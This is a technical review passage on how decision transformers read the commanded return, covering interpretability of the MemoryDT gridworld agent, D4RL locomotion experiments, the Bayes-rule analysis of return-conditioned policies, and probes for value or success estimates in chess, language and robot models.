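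Two decoys mostly scored between 0.80 and 0.90, and at best 0.92. No such view had occurred in training, so the network cannot have memorised a response to it. The scores probably fell short of 1 because, as Bloom and Bailey found, the two decoys moved the feature less than a real change of instruction did.

The effect of a single decoy was less predictable. It was about half that of a real change in roughly half the cases, and almost zero in some others. In one situation, a key at one position had 0.43 times the effect of both decoys together, while a key at the other position had 0.03 times. The simple sum of +1s and −1s therefore describes the input better than it describes how the later layers use it.

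To check that the decoys worked through the instruction feature, Bloom and Bailey also varied the feature's value directly in the embedding of the first view and plotted the logit difference against that value. The curves closely resembled those from the decoys, and Bloom and Bailey concluded that the feature "entirely explains" the decoys' effect. This is strong evidence that the feature controls the turn, but it doesn't quite show that the feature explains the whole effect. A stricter test would add the decoys while holding the feature at its original value, to see whether any effect remained.

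The curves also differed between situations. Some were S-shaped and others nearly straight, which led Bloom and Bailey to suspect that the network uses the same feature through more than one mechanism.

The decoys also worked on a second network, which Bloom and Bailey had trained on the same data but with a different type of MLP. Their effect was closer to that of a real change of instruction than in the first network, and sometimes exceeded it, although individual decoys varied just as much. The feature is therefore unlikely to be specific to one training run. Bloom and Bailey did not find the transfer surprising, because the two networks are so similar.

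With the key on the left and the ball on the right, at a command of 0.892, reversing the feature did not reverse the turn. Bloom and Bailey concluded that MemoryDT does not quite implement the XOR rule. They did not explain the failure, but it occurred in the layout that produces the look back. The correct turn in this layout is right for a ball instruction and left for a key instruction, but the network tends to replace the left turn with three right turns. Its first action is then a right turn under either instruction. The logit difference measures only that first action, so it could miss a reversal in where the agent finally goes.

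These experiments show that MemoryDT uses its representation of the instruction. The feature indicates which kind of object to match, and the network combines it with the layout and the command to choose a turn. Bloom and Bailey did not look for a representation of the route to the object, and the model's behaviour gives little reason to expect one.

### The unexplained path of the return

Most of the evidence on the commanded return comes from two observations in the first post. One concerns an attention head in the first layer. When the commanded return was 0.90, the view and action tokens attended to the first view, which contains the instruction. When Bloom changed all the return tokens to 0, the view tokens still attended to the first view, but the action tokens and the later return tokens attended to the return token from the third step of the episode. The commanded return can therefore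 change which tokens a head attends to. Bloom did not explain why the head attended to the third step's return token, or show that the change affects the action.

The other observation comes from activation patching in the look-back layout. Bloom first changed the instruction from a key to a ball, which moved the logit difference from −0.066 to −8.275 (negative values favour turning right). Patching indicated that information about the instruction passed directly from the first view to the token at which the network chooses the turn.

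Bloom then changed the command instead, at every return token, which moved the difference from −0.066 to −5.096. Copying the output of the layer-1 MLP (the middle one, counting from 0) from the first run into the second restored 87% of the gap, bringing the difference back to about −0.72. Doing the same with the next MLP restored nothing. Bloom found this strange and wondered whether it was a mistake.

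Both results can be correct. The output of the middle MLP remains in the residual stream, so it can affect the logits without passing through the last MLP. The result is still surprising, because Bloom also found that the number of MLP neurons pushing directly towards "left", "right" or "forward" rises from layer to layer.

The commands that *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* gives for the two runs conflict with its own description of the behaviour. It gives the command as 0 in the run with −0.066 and as 0.90 in the run with −5.096, but it describes the network's look back as undecided at about 0.9 and strongly favouring the right at 0. The instruction test also suggests that the post has swapped the two commands somewhere. When the instruction is a ball and the ball is on the right, a strong preference for the right leads to success, as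 one would expect at a high command, but the post describes it as failing at a command of 0.

Even with the labels exchanged, the test covers only an unusual case. With this instruction and layout, a right turn is the most probable first action at both commands, so the patching compares an uncertain right turn with a confident one. The middle MLP might carry the signal that reverses the turn in general, or it might only help to suppress the look back. Repeating the test with the other three combinations of instruction and layout, where the two commands produce opposite turns, would help distinguish these possibilities.

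Bloom and Bailey did not analyse the computation between the embeddings and the action, but planned to trace its circuits later. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* extracts small circuits from an agent with a recurrent memory, and reports that a small subset of the agent's parameters is enough to control goal-directed behaviour.

*Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* adds only one point about the target return: unpublished results suggest that the network can detect "discrete ranges of RTG" (return-to-go). If so, each range might select one pattern of behaviour, which would fit the network's failure to learn how the return depends on time. Varying the target return from 0 to 0.9 could test this by showing whether the activations change in steps or smoothly. The post doesn't identify the ranges or the components that detect them.

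## How decision transformers on control benchmarks read the return token

In both gridworlds the reward came only at the end of the episode, so every return token in the context held the same number. In simulated locomotion the agent earns reward at every step, mostly for moving forward, so the return-to-go changes each time. The return tokens then contain information about past rewards as well as the future return the user wants.

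Most research on these tasks uses D4RL, a public collection of recorded episodes from simulated robots such as the one-legged hopper, the two-legged walker2d and halfcheetah, and the four-legged ant. A "medium" dataset comes from a policy about a third as good as an expert. "Medium-replay" contains the episodes an agent generated while learning to reach that level, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert episodes. Scores are usually scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

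### The redundancy of past returns

*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* argues that only the latest return-to-go should matter for the next action. Its first premise is arithmetic. Each return-to-go equals the reward at that step plus the next return-to-go, so a sequence of them carries the same information as the past rewards and the latest value:

(R̂₁, R̂₂, …, R̂ₜ) ⇔ (r₁, …, rₜ₋₁) and R̂ₜ

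For example, the tokens 1,800, 1,797 and 1,795 are equivalent to rewards of 3 and 2 followed by a return-to-go of 1,795.

The other premise is that past rewards add nothing to past observations and actions. It comes from the standard theory of partially observable problems, in which an agent can condense its history into a belief state, a probability for each state the environment might be in. The belief state is all that an optimal decision requires, and the rule for updating it uses observations and actions but not rewards. The policy can therefore drop every return except the last:

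π(aₜ | R̂₁, …, R̂ₜ, history) = π(aₜ | R̂ₜ, history)

A decision transformer learns to imitate recorded actions, not to make optimal decisions, so the theory does not quite fit. The conclusion still holds for locomotion, where the reward depends mainly on speed and effort, which the network can already infer from the states and actions. It is less certain for other tasks. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* acknowledges that rewards sometimes carry information that observations lack. Even when rewards add no information, they may help a network learn to distinguish states that look alike but lead to very different rewards.

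The experiments compare a standard decision transformer with two altered versions, each trained from scratch. One masks all the return tokens except the latest. The other, the Decoupled Decision Transformer, has no return tokens in its input at all, which leaves two tokens per step instead of three. The latest return enters only after the last layer, where a linear map converts it into a scale γ and a shift β for each coordinate of the output vector x:

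x′ = γ(R̂ₜ) ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β(R̂ₜ)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the coordinates of x, ε is a small constant, and ⊙ is coordinate-wise multiplication. A small MLP then turns x′ into an action.

| Dataset | Standard | Past returns masked | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper, medium-replay | 83.1 | 82.7 | 92.5 |
| walker2d, medium-replay | 66.9 | 67.2 | 77.6 |
| halfcheetah, medium-replay | 36.2 | 36.6 | 37.8 |
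| hopper, medium | 68.3 | 69.1 | 99.4 |
| walker2d, medium | 74.3 | 74.1 | 78.6 |
| halfcheetah, medium | 42.5 | 43.2 | 43.0 |
| hopper, medium-expert | 106.8 | 107.7 | 111.1 |
| walker2d, medium-expert | 108.6 | 107.9 | 109.5 |
| halfcheetah, medium-expert | 88.1 | 89.6 | 94.2 |
| Average | 75.0 | 75.3 | 82.6 |

Masking the past returns barely changes the scores, which is good evidence that the network doesn't need them. But there is little support for the claim that the redundant tokens harm performance, because masking them yields only about a twentieth of the gain from decoupling. Most of the improvement comes from the new way of feeding in the latest return, and nearly half of it is on one dataset, hopper-medium. On the puzzle game 2048, where the return stays constant until the end, all three versions score 0.93.

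These results also don't show how an ordinary decision transformer uses its past returns, if it uses them at all. It may rely on them even if a network trained without them can learn to act without them. To find out, a researcher would have to change the past returns given to a trained model while keeping the latest one fixed.

In the decoupled design, the transformer computes the same vector x whatever the target return is, and only the small network at the end can combine the two. That network could still compare the target with an estimate of the attainable return, if x contains one. But the target cannot affect attention or any plan that the transformer develops across its layers. Since the design scores well, an agent can score well on these benchmarks without using the target in those ways.

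*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* attributes the gain to a change in attention. Averaged over the first 1,000 steps of running each policy on hopper and halfcheetah, the standard model's attention was spread over much of its 30-step context, while the decoupled model's was concentrated on the most recent steps. Concentrating on recent steps suits tasks where the present state is enough to choose an action. But the paper publishes attention maps for only these two models. Without a map for the masked version, or an experiment that changes only the attention pattern, it is unclear whether sharper attention caused the higher scores.

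### Little attention, little use?

Earlier studies had found that return tokens receive little attention. *Decision ConvFormer* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) plotted the first-layer attention of a decision transformer trained on hopper-medium, and the weights dipped at every return token. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) found the same in one trained on ant-medium-replay, where the state token that produces the action attended mainly to other state tokens. This model also kept collecting reward at a steady rate after passing its target. The paper concluded that the return is nearly lost on its way through the network because attention weights sum to one and the states take most of the total.

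A small weight does not establish this by itself, because the influence of the return depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose that a change of command moves the return token's value vector by Δv, and that u is the direction in the residual stream that affects the action. If the weight α stays fixed, the direct effect is

change in action = α (u · Δv)

The effect is 1 when α = 0.02 and u · Δv = 50, but 0 when α = 0.5 and Δv is perpendicular to u. A first-layer map also doesn't show indirect routes, such as when information about the return reaches an earlier action token first and then the state token in a later layer.

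Kim and colleagues also set all the return tokens of a trained model to zero at run time, again on hopper-medium. The decision transformer's score fell only slightly, about as much as when they zeroed the past actions. A return token of zero amounts to a command to collect no more reward, so a model that followed it should have scored badly. In this case, the small attention weights did coincide with little use of the return.

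The training data, rather than the architecture, may explain why the return has little effect. Hopper-medium comes from a single policy, so the return may say little about which action that policy took. In datasets that mix several policies, the agent's recent speed and movements may already show which policy recorded the episode, much as MemoryDT's past actions could distinguish a careful agent from an erratic one. A network that can infer the policy from the history gains little from the return. If so, the return should matter most in the first few steps, when there is little history, but none of these studies tests this.

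It is also a mistake to treat a large attention weight as proof that the model uses the return. Tanaka and colleagues built a model with two separate routes for the return. In one, each state or action token attends only to return tokens, so the returns receive all of the attention by construction. In the other, the return from the same step directly scales and shifts each state and action token. The table gives each version's average gap between commanded and achieved return on medium-replay data, as a fraction of the standard model's gap.

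| Route for the return | ant | hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to returns only | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Scaling and shifting only | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.36 |

On hopper, full attention to the returns removed only about 7 percent of the error. The exact figure is uncertain because the result varied a good deal between training runs, but the direct route did better on both bodies without any attention to the returns.

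Kim and colleagues replaced attention entirely with convolution, which mixes tokens from the current and previous steps in proportions fixed by training. Zeroing the returns cut this model's score by more than 40 percent, while zeroing the actions had no effect. Part of the drop may reflect an unfamiliar input, but a model that relies on the return would also do worse without it. They also cite a finding by Lawson and Qureshi that swapping a decision transformer's attention parameters for those learned on a different locomotion task barely reduces performance. If so, attention maps may be of little use for explaining how a particular policy works.

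### A plain network with the same input

A policy can use a target return without a transformer. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) trained an MLP with two hidden layers to choose actions from only the current state and the average reward per step it should collect from then on. Across twelve locomotion datasets, its average score was 54.7, compared with 57.0 for the decision transformer.

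Their comparison also includes a policy with no target input, which imitated the best tenth of the episodes in each dataset and averaged 56.2. Imitating all the episodes gave 39.6. A return label can therefore be useful in training, where it separates good episodes from bad ones, even if the trained network hardly responds to changes in it. Researchers usually obtain the benchmark score at a single high target return, so the score is a poor measure of how a model uses its target.

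When Emmons and colleagues varied the target return for an MLP trained on data from two policies, its returns matched those of one policy or the other, with none in between. Behaviour selection would produce this pattern, which resembles the coarse control of Bloom's one-layer model.

### Teaching the model an order of returns

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* mainly changes the training objective, whereas Tanaka and colleagues changed the architecture. On halfcheetah, several kinds of decision transformer behaved almost identically whatever return the user requested. The paper attributes this to ordinary training, which treats returns as input numbers and never teaches the model that a higher return should lead to better behaviour.

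During training, Q-Align DT runs the model twice on the same history, the second time with an amount δ added to every return token in the context. The differences between the tokens stay the same, and so do the past rewards they imply. Because the shift changes only the target return, it isolates the target's effect better than setting the tokens to zero does.

A separate network, the critic, then rates the two resulting actions. It estimates Q(s, a), the return that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. If δ is positive, the second action should have a Q-value at least as high as the first, and if δ is negative, at most as high. The additional loss is

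|Q(s, a with shift) − Q(s, a without shift)| if the order is wrong, and 0 otherwise.

If raising the command lowers the Q-value from 50 to 47, the loss is 3. If the Q-value rises, the loss is 0, whether it rises to 51 or to 80. The loss therefore discourages drops in Q-value but doesn't determine how much the Q-value should rise, so the model still has to learn how commands correspond to particular returns by imitating the recorded episodes. In a standard decision transformer, the token describes how an episode turned out. Here it also ranks actions, because the loss penalizes the model when a higher command leads to an action with a lower Q-value.

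On hopper, the shift δ has a standard deviation of 10,000, although the benchmark's returns span only about 3,250. The loss must often compare an ordinary target return with one far outside the range of the data, so much of what the model learns from it is a coarse distinction between high and low targets.

Averaged over nine datasets, the typical gap between commanded and achieved scores was 21.4 for the standard model. Adding a small convolution to the attention inputs reduced the gap to 19.3, adding the new loss reduced it to 12.8, and adding both reduced it to 9.1. Most of the improvement came from training the same architecture differently, so the model's insensitivity to the commanded score cannot be due to the architecture alone.

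The outcome depends on what the critic has learned. When it stopped learning after an initial training phase, the gap on the medium datasets rose from 9.2 to 28.0, largely because agents given low commands fell over early. Adding noise to the critic's estimates did much less damage. On halfcheetah-medium, the most severe noise lowered the score only from 65.5 to 63.4, which makes sense if how the critic ranks actions matters more than the exact values it gives them.

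The trained model acts without the critic, and higher commands make it run faster. It may have learned to estimate values itself, or learned a graded set of gaits and a rule for choosing among them. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* measures behaviour and does not probe the activations, so its results cannot show which of these the model learned.

### Statistics of the state embeddings

*How Intrinsic Motivation Shapes Learned Representations in Decision Transformers*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, examines how the network embeds states rather than how it reads the return token. It studies Elastic Decision Transformers, which adjust how much history they use. The data are fixed, so intrinsic motivation, usually a reward for exploring, is only an extra training loss here. A small network learns to predict the output of a frozen random network, and its prediction error also trains the decision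 transformer. One variant applies this loss to the state embeddings and the other to the transformer's outputs.

In *Toward Explainable Offline RL*, Guiducci, Rizzo and Dimitri (2025) recorded the state embeddings while each model ran for an episode, and measured their total variance (the trace of the covariance matrix), their average length, and the average cosine similarity between pairs. A cosine similarity near 0 means the vectors are nearly orthogonal. The first two measures capture almost the same thing here, because total variance equals the average squared length minus the squared length of the average vector, and the average vector is short.

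For each body, they reported the measure that correlated most strongly with performance on the medium datasets:

| Body | Measure | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| ant | Total variance | −0.907 |
| halfcheetah | Total variance | +0.850 |
| hopper | Cosine similarity | +0.658 |
| walker2d | Cosine similarity | −0.950 |

Guiducci and colleagues take these patterns to explain why the extra loss improves performance. The correlations are much weaker evidence than they look, because each is calculated from only three points, one each for the standard model and the two variants. Even if two quantities were unrelated, three points would give a correlation of at least 0.95 in either direction about one time in five, and choosing the best of several measures makes this more likely. The same calculation on their medium-replay figures gives about +0.4 for ant instead of −0.907, although the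 signs for the other three bodies stay the same.

More data would not make the result causal, because the extra loss changes many things in the network at once, and any of them could affect both the embeddings and the score. A causal test would alter one property, such as the cosine similarity, and keep the rest of the model as constant as possible. The analysis also leaves out the return tokens, so it provides no direct evidence of how the model represents its target.

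Moodley, Thambi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces*, examined attention in models that play scenes from the video game *Doom*. They gave each component of an action, such as turning or shooting, its own token. Several attention heads attended to key moments. In one episode, the attack tokens attended to a frame from about ten steps earlier, in which the agent fired at an enemy. The researchers did not intervene on these heads or analyse the return tokens.

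None of these studies traces a circuit from the return token to the action, although Bloom did so in part for the one-layer gridworld model. Running a model with and without the uniform shift from Q-Align DT would suit activation patching, because the two runs would differ only in the command. The model would have to respond to that change, and a standard decision transformer on halfcheetah barely responds to it.

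## The commanded return and the return the model expects

A decision transformer may compute an estimate of the expected return internally, but it does not output one. Probability theory shows that a perfectly trained model's actions would reveal less about returns than a full estimate would.

### The policy that training aims at

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a decision transformer's output would equal p(a | s, R), the share of action a among recorded episodes that passed through state s and went on to earn return R. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, used Bayes' rule to show what this policy consists of. Let b(a | s) be the data policy, the behaviour that produced the training episodes. There are two ways to write the probability that action a and return R both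 follow state s:

p(R | s) × p(a | s, R) = b(a | s) × p(R | s, a)

Dividing by p(R | s) gives the ideal return-conditioned policy:

p(a | s, R) = b(a | s) × p(R | s, a) / p(R | s)

Here p(R | s, a) is the probability of return R after action a if the data policy chooses all later actions, and p(R | s) is the average of this probability over the data policy's actions. In a decision transformer, s stands for everything in the context except the command. For continuous returns, *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula with probability densities.

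The ideal policy therefore starts from the data policy and favours the actions that led to R unusually often. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that p(R | s, a) is the quantity that distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole range of possible returns instead of their average, learns explicitly. A decision transformer has no output for it, but its action probabilities reveal ratios of it. For two actions A and B and two commands R and R′,

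[p(A | s, R) / p(B | s, R)] ÷ [p(A | s, R′) / p(B | s, R′)] = [p(R | s, A) / p(R | s, B)] ÷ [p(R′ | s, A) / p(R′ | s, B)]

The data policy cancels out when we divide the odds of an action at one command by its odds at another. Suppose that a model gives action B four times the probability of action A at a command of 10, but only half the probability of A at a command of 6. The odds differ by a factor of 8, so in the training data, a return of 10 must have favoured B over A eight times as strongly as a return of 6 did. Anyone who can vary the command can calculate this ratio without examining the network's internals.

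The formula describes the network's outputs but not how the network computes them. One network could estimate the likelihood of each return and reweight the data policy, while another could store a separate set of action probabilities for each range of commands. If both networks fit the data perfectly, they would behave identically at every command in the data.

### A command that selects a gamble

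Suppose that the data policy chooses A and B equally often in some state. A always returns 6. B returns 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, so its expected return is 2. The data policy's value is the average of the two, 4. At a command of 10, the formula gives

p(B | 10) = 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 1

When the user asks for a return of 10, the model always chooses B, because only B ever returned 10. It earns 2 on average, half of what the data policy earned. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general problem as choosing actions with a high upper tail of returns instead of a high expected return.

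A command of 6 selects A and earns 6, the best possible average. Commands of 0 and 10 both select B. No episode returned 8, so at a command of 8 the formula divides zero by zero, and the action depends on how the network generalises.

If B in this example returned 10 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.2, its expected return would be 9 instead of 2, and it would be the better choice. Yet the ideal policy would still choose A at a command of 6 and B at commands of 0 and 10, the only three commands that occur in the data. Its action probabilities show which action tends to accompany a given return, but here they don't depend on B's expected return. A network can therefore reach the lowest possible training loss in this state without representing that expected return.

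Even p(10 | s, B) = 0.2 can have two meanings. After B, the environment may give a return of 10 one time in five whatever the agent does next, or B may lead to a second choice that the data policy got right one time in five. In the second case, a command of 10 selects B and then the right second choice, so the agent gets a return of 10 every time. The ideal policy treats both cases alike at the first step, although commanding 10 is a mistake only in the first case.

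### The criticism and the replies

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a small gambling task in which no commanded return makes the agent choose the best option every time. The data policy picks each of three options a third of the time. One option always returns 1, and another returns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Commanding a return of 1 does not single out the safe option, because the gamble can also return 1. At that command, an ideal return-conditioned policy takes the safe option two thirds of the time and the gamble one third of the time, for an average of −0.17. A trained decision transformer averaged −0.02 at its best command, while an algorithm that learns values earned the full 1.0. On the puzzle game 2048, training on twenty times as much data did not improve the return-conditioned agent, so a shortage of data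 was not the cause.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved how far the achieved return can fall below the commanded one. Suppose that at every step the environment departs from its usual response with probability at most ε, that the commanded return occurs in the data with probability at least α from each starting state, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the program subtracts each reward from the command, as a decision transformer's does, the ideal policy satisfies

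average commanded return − average achieved return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where H is the number of steps in an episode. In a deterministic environment ε is 0, and the policy earns whatever it is told to earn, provided the data contain that return. The factor 1/α allows for the fact that a rare return is more likely to have come from luck. The theorem assumes unlimited data, and even a deterministic task may need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the episode, because the model has to see whole episodes with high returns. Algorithms that learn values can combine good parts of different episodes.

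This explains why the problem attracted little attention at first. Researchers had tested decision transformers on simulated robots and Atari games, which are deterministic or nearly so. In these environments, the commanded return and the return the agent then obtains can agree closely, and this agreement is not evidence that the network estimates the return it will obtain.

One remedy is to change the label. Paster and colleagues trained a network to sort episodes into clusters that reflect the agent's actions but not luck in the environment, then labelled every episode with the average return of its cluster. In the gamble, each episode with A would get the label 6 and each episode with B the label 2, whether it won or lost. A user who commands the highest label gets A. The method reached 1.0 on the gambling task. It needs a second network that predicts the environment's next state, because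 training detects luck by checking whether the cluster label improves those predictions.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) objected in *Dichotomy of Control* that two very different behaviours can share an average return, so a policy conditioned on that number would blend them. They replaced the return with a learned vector that summarises the rest of the episode, and penalised any information in it about random rewards and transitions. At run time their program compares outcomes outside the policy. It samples many such vectors, estimates the expected return of each with a separate value function trained for that purpose, and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate.

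Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, defends conditioning itself and locates the fault in the choice of what counts as success. Russo considers a policy that imitates only the episodes that met some yes-or-no criterion, and proves that exact imitation of this kind can never lower the rate of success. At each state, the relative gain from changing the choice of action there equals a quantity that Russo calls action-influence:

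action-influence = (standard deviation of the success probability across actions / its mean)²

Both are taken over the data policy's choices. In the gamble, success might mean "the return is 10". The success probabilities are 0 for A and 0.2 for B, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the action-influence is 1 and the success rate should double. It does, from 0.1 to 0.2, while the expected return falls from 4 to 2. Other criteria give different results:

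| Criterion for success | Success after A | Success after B | New probability of A | Success rate before and after | New expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return is 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10, 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Return is at least 6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.60, 0.87 | 5.3 |
| Random draw with probability return/10 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.40, 0.50 | 5.0 |

Conditioning on each criterion raises its success rate, as the theorem requires. With the random draw, the success rate is proportional to the expected return, so the expected return must rise too. None of the criteria reaches 6, because conditioning only shifts the data policy's action probabilities. Russo gives an extreme case with two options that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time. Imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent, one hundredth of the possible gain.

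The reply is sound, but it still leaves a user who commands a return with a guarantee only about the chance of getting exactly that return, which may have little to do with the average return. The guarantee also assumes exact conditional probabilities, so it does not cover a network that generalises to a command outside its training data.

### Models that predict a return

Some decision transformers do have an output for the return. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one model on 41 Atari games, using episodes from agents at every stage of learning. They moved the return token so that it comes after the observation and before the action, and trained the network to predict it. The network outputs a probability for each of a range of possible returns, given what it has seen so far. At run time the program multiplies these probabilities by a factor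 that favours high returns:

p*(R) ∝ p(R | history) × exp(κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

R_low and R_high are the bounds on the return, and κ, which Lee and colleagues set to 10, controls the strength of the tilt. At every step, the program draws a return from p*, appends it to the sequence and draws an action given that return. Nobody has to choose a command, and the target stays plausible under the model. The model beat an otherwise similar network without returns in 31 of the 41 games. A smaller version trained on all the episodes also beat a network without returns trained only on the best tenth of them.

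In the gamble, this model would predict returns of 0, 6 and 10 with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean of this distribution is 4, so the network explicitly estimates the data policy's value. With bounds of 0 and 10, the tilt raises the probability of 10 from 0.1 to 0.92. The program then nearly always sets 10 as its target, takes B, and earns about 2.3. A gentler tilt with κ = 1 would earn about 4.3. The tilt keeps the target plausible, and 10 is a plausible return here, but the program still does not separate lucky returns from returns its actions can bring about.

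The model's outputs do contain the information that the ordinary policy lacks. Bayes' rule turns them into a return distribution for each action:

p(10 | B) = p(10) × p(B | 10) / [p(0) × p(B | 0) + p(10) × p(B | 10)] = 0.1 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.2

This gives B an expected return of 2 and A an expected return of 6. The procedure for choosing actions does not make this calculation, so a network can represent the relevant values without using them to choose actions.

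*Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) adds an estimate of the best attainable return and uses it to choose how much history the model sees. Suppose a good and a bad episode pass through the same state. A model whose input includes the bad start will tend to predict a bad continuation, since that is what followed in the data. If the history leaves out the start, the model can predict the good episode's continuation instead. The program therefore truncates the history to several lengths, estimates the best attainable return for each, and uses the length with the highest estimate to choose an action.

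The network learns this estimate through expectile regression, a form of averaging that penalises errors in one direction more than the other. Wu and colleagues penalised an estimate that was too low 99 times as heavily as one that was too high by the same amount, which pushes the estimate close to the highest return in the data. On medium-replay data, where episodes vary most in quality, this raised the hopper's score from 61.9 for an ordinary decision transformer to 89.0. The same network with a fixed history of 20 steps scored 67.6, so adjusting the length accounts for much of the gain. On medium data the scores hardly changed.

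"Attainable" here means attained at least occasionally. In the gamble, the same regression estimates a return of 9.4, although no policy can average more than 6. Wu and colleagues also don't use the estimate as the command. They found that choosing the command with Lee and colleagues' tilted return distribution gave better actions. Later models do feed a predicted return to the policy. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) cites one that takes the prediction from separately trained value functions and another that estimates it by expectile regression.

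Researchers trained the networks to produce all of these estimates. The estimates show that a transformer can both predict returns and choose actions, but they don't show that a transformer trained only to predict actions would also learn to predict returns.

### How to look for an unstated estimate

To find such an estimate in an ordinary decision transformer, a researcher first has to decide which quantity to look for. The gamble separates four candidates that coincide, or nearly so, on many benchmarks:

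| Quantity | At a command of 6 | At a command of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded return | 6 | 10 |
| Expected return under the data policy | 4 | 4 |
| Expected return under the model's own policy | 6 | 2 |
| Best possible expected return | 6 | 6 |

If the researcher raises the command from 6 to 10 in the same state, a copy of the command rises, an estimate of the data policy's value stays the same, and an accurate forecast of the model's own results falls. If the researcher instead changes the state and keeps the command fixed, a copy of the command should stay constant while a value estimate changes with the state. Each change of command should shift all the return tokens by the same amount, as in the training of Q-Align DT.

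An ordinary probe for value can easily mislead, because it may be detecting only the commanded return. In the training data, the command is the return-to-go, which is a sample from the distribution whose mean is the data policy's value, so command and value are strongly correlated. If value has a standard deviation of 3 across states and returns vary around it with a standard deviation of 1, a probe that uses only the command would explain 9/(9 + 1), or 90 percent, of the variance in value.

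The researcher can remove this shortcut by partialling out the command, which means subtracting whatever the command alone predicts from both the value v and the activations h:

ṽ = v − (c₀ + c₁R), h̃ = h − (d₀ + d₁R)

and then fitting a linear probe from h̃ to ṽ. If the relationship with R is curved, the subtraction needs a more flexible function. The researcher could also assign commands at random across states, which removes the correlation at the source, but many of the resulting pairs would be unlike anything in training. In either case the probe has to beat one fitted to the raw state, because value is partly a function of the state and may be easy to read from it.

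Even then, the probe may be detecting a simpler quantity that correlates with value. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a probe that explained at least 97.7 percent of the variance in a puzzle-playing agent's value output, probably by counting the squares the agent was about to step on. High probe scores are also weak evidence that a representation is useful for decisions. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared four models on an object-pushing task. Their probe scores for state, action and goal differed by less than 0.03 in R², the share of variance explained, but their success rates ranged from 49 to 93 percent. The final step therefore has to be the edit described earlier, which changes the estimate without changing the command.

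No published study appears to have run this whole test on a decision transformer. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* covers only the first part, in which the commanded return changes while the states stay fixed. It shifts every return token by the same amount.

### Player skill, progress and success in other networks

Networks that receive no commanded return avoid the main confound, because they have no command to copy. Karvonen's 2024 chess transformers are an early example, since they had to estimate player skill from the moves. Karvonen first trained a probe to predict a player's rating. Its average error was 150 points, but a probe on an untrained network had an average error of only 215, because most players in the data had similar ratings. Karvonen then used the probe only to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, which gave a much clearer gap between trained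 and untrained networks.

Skill was easiest to read at the last layer, whereas the position of the pieces was easiest to read earlier. Karvonen suggested that the network computes the board and some candidate moves in parallel with the skill estimate, which then influences the choice of move. Subtracting the skill vector cut the larger network's win rate in ordinary games from 69.6 to 11.9 percent, which supports a causal role for the skill estimate. But a strong player may be in a lost position, so the result does not show that the network estimates the outcome of the game.

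In language models, the quantity is closer to value. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) fits a linear estimator to Qwen3-4B's hidden states and measures of its uncertainty about the next word. The estimates have a correlation of 0.834 with the value they are meant to predict, and more flexible probes did not improve it. Qwen3-4B also has no commanded return to compare with the estimate.

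Robot policies provide the most direct recent evidence. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, outputs movements, and is usually trained to imitate demonstrations. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, tested whether such models nevertheless represent how likely they are to succeed. They collected 1,400 successful and failed attempts at simulated tabletop tasks. They labeled every frame of a failed attempt 0. In a successful attempt, they labeled the last frame 1 and each earlier frame 0.99 times the label of the frame after it.

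Linear probes predicted these labels fairly well from several networks. The table gives the R² of the best layer in each:

| Source of features | New attempts at familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5, a robot policy | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| OpenVLA, a robot policy | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2, a general image encoder | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP, a general image encoder | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
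| Robot's joint and gripper readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Elapsed share of the episode | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Zhang and colleagues also compared frames from the same task and time step, so that the probes could not use either to predict the label. Averaged over ten runs, probes on Pi0.5 picked the frame with the higher label 92 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for shuffled labels. The features clearly contain some information about the scene. But probes on DINOv2 and CLIP, which were not trained on robot control, do nearly as well as those on the robot policies, and the best features in Pi0.5 come from its vision encoder, which does not process the instruction. Much of the information the probes use may simply be visible in the image, such as whether the bowl is near the plate.

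Changing the instruction while keeping the image fixed is the closest these experiments come to varying the command with the state fixed. An estimate of success at the instructed task should generally be higher for the original instruction than for an unrelated one, at least in frames where the robot has made progress. The results did not show this consistently:

| Probe on Pi0.5 | Mean score, original minus swapped | Original scored higher |
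|---|---|---|
| Final layer, first training run | +0.12 | 53.7% |
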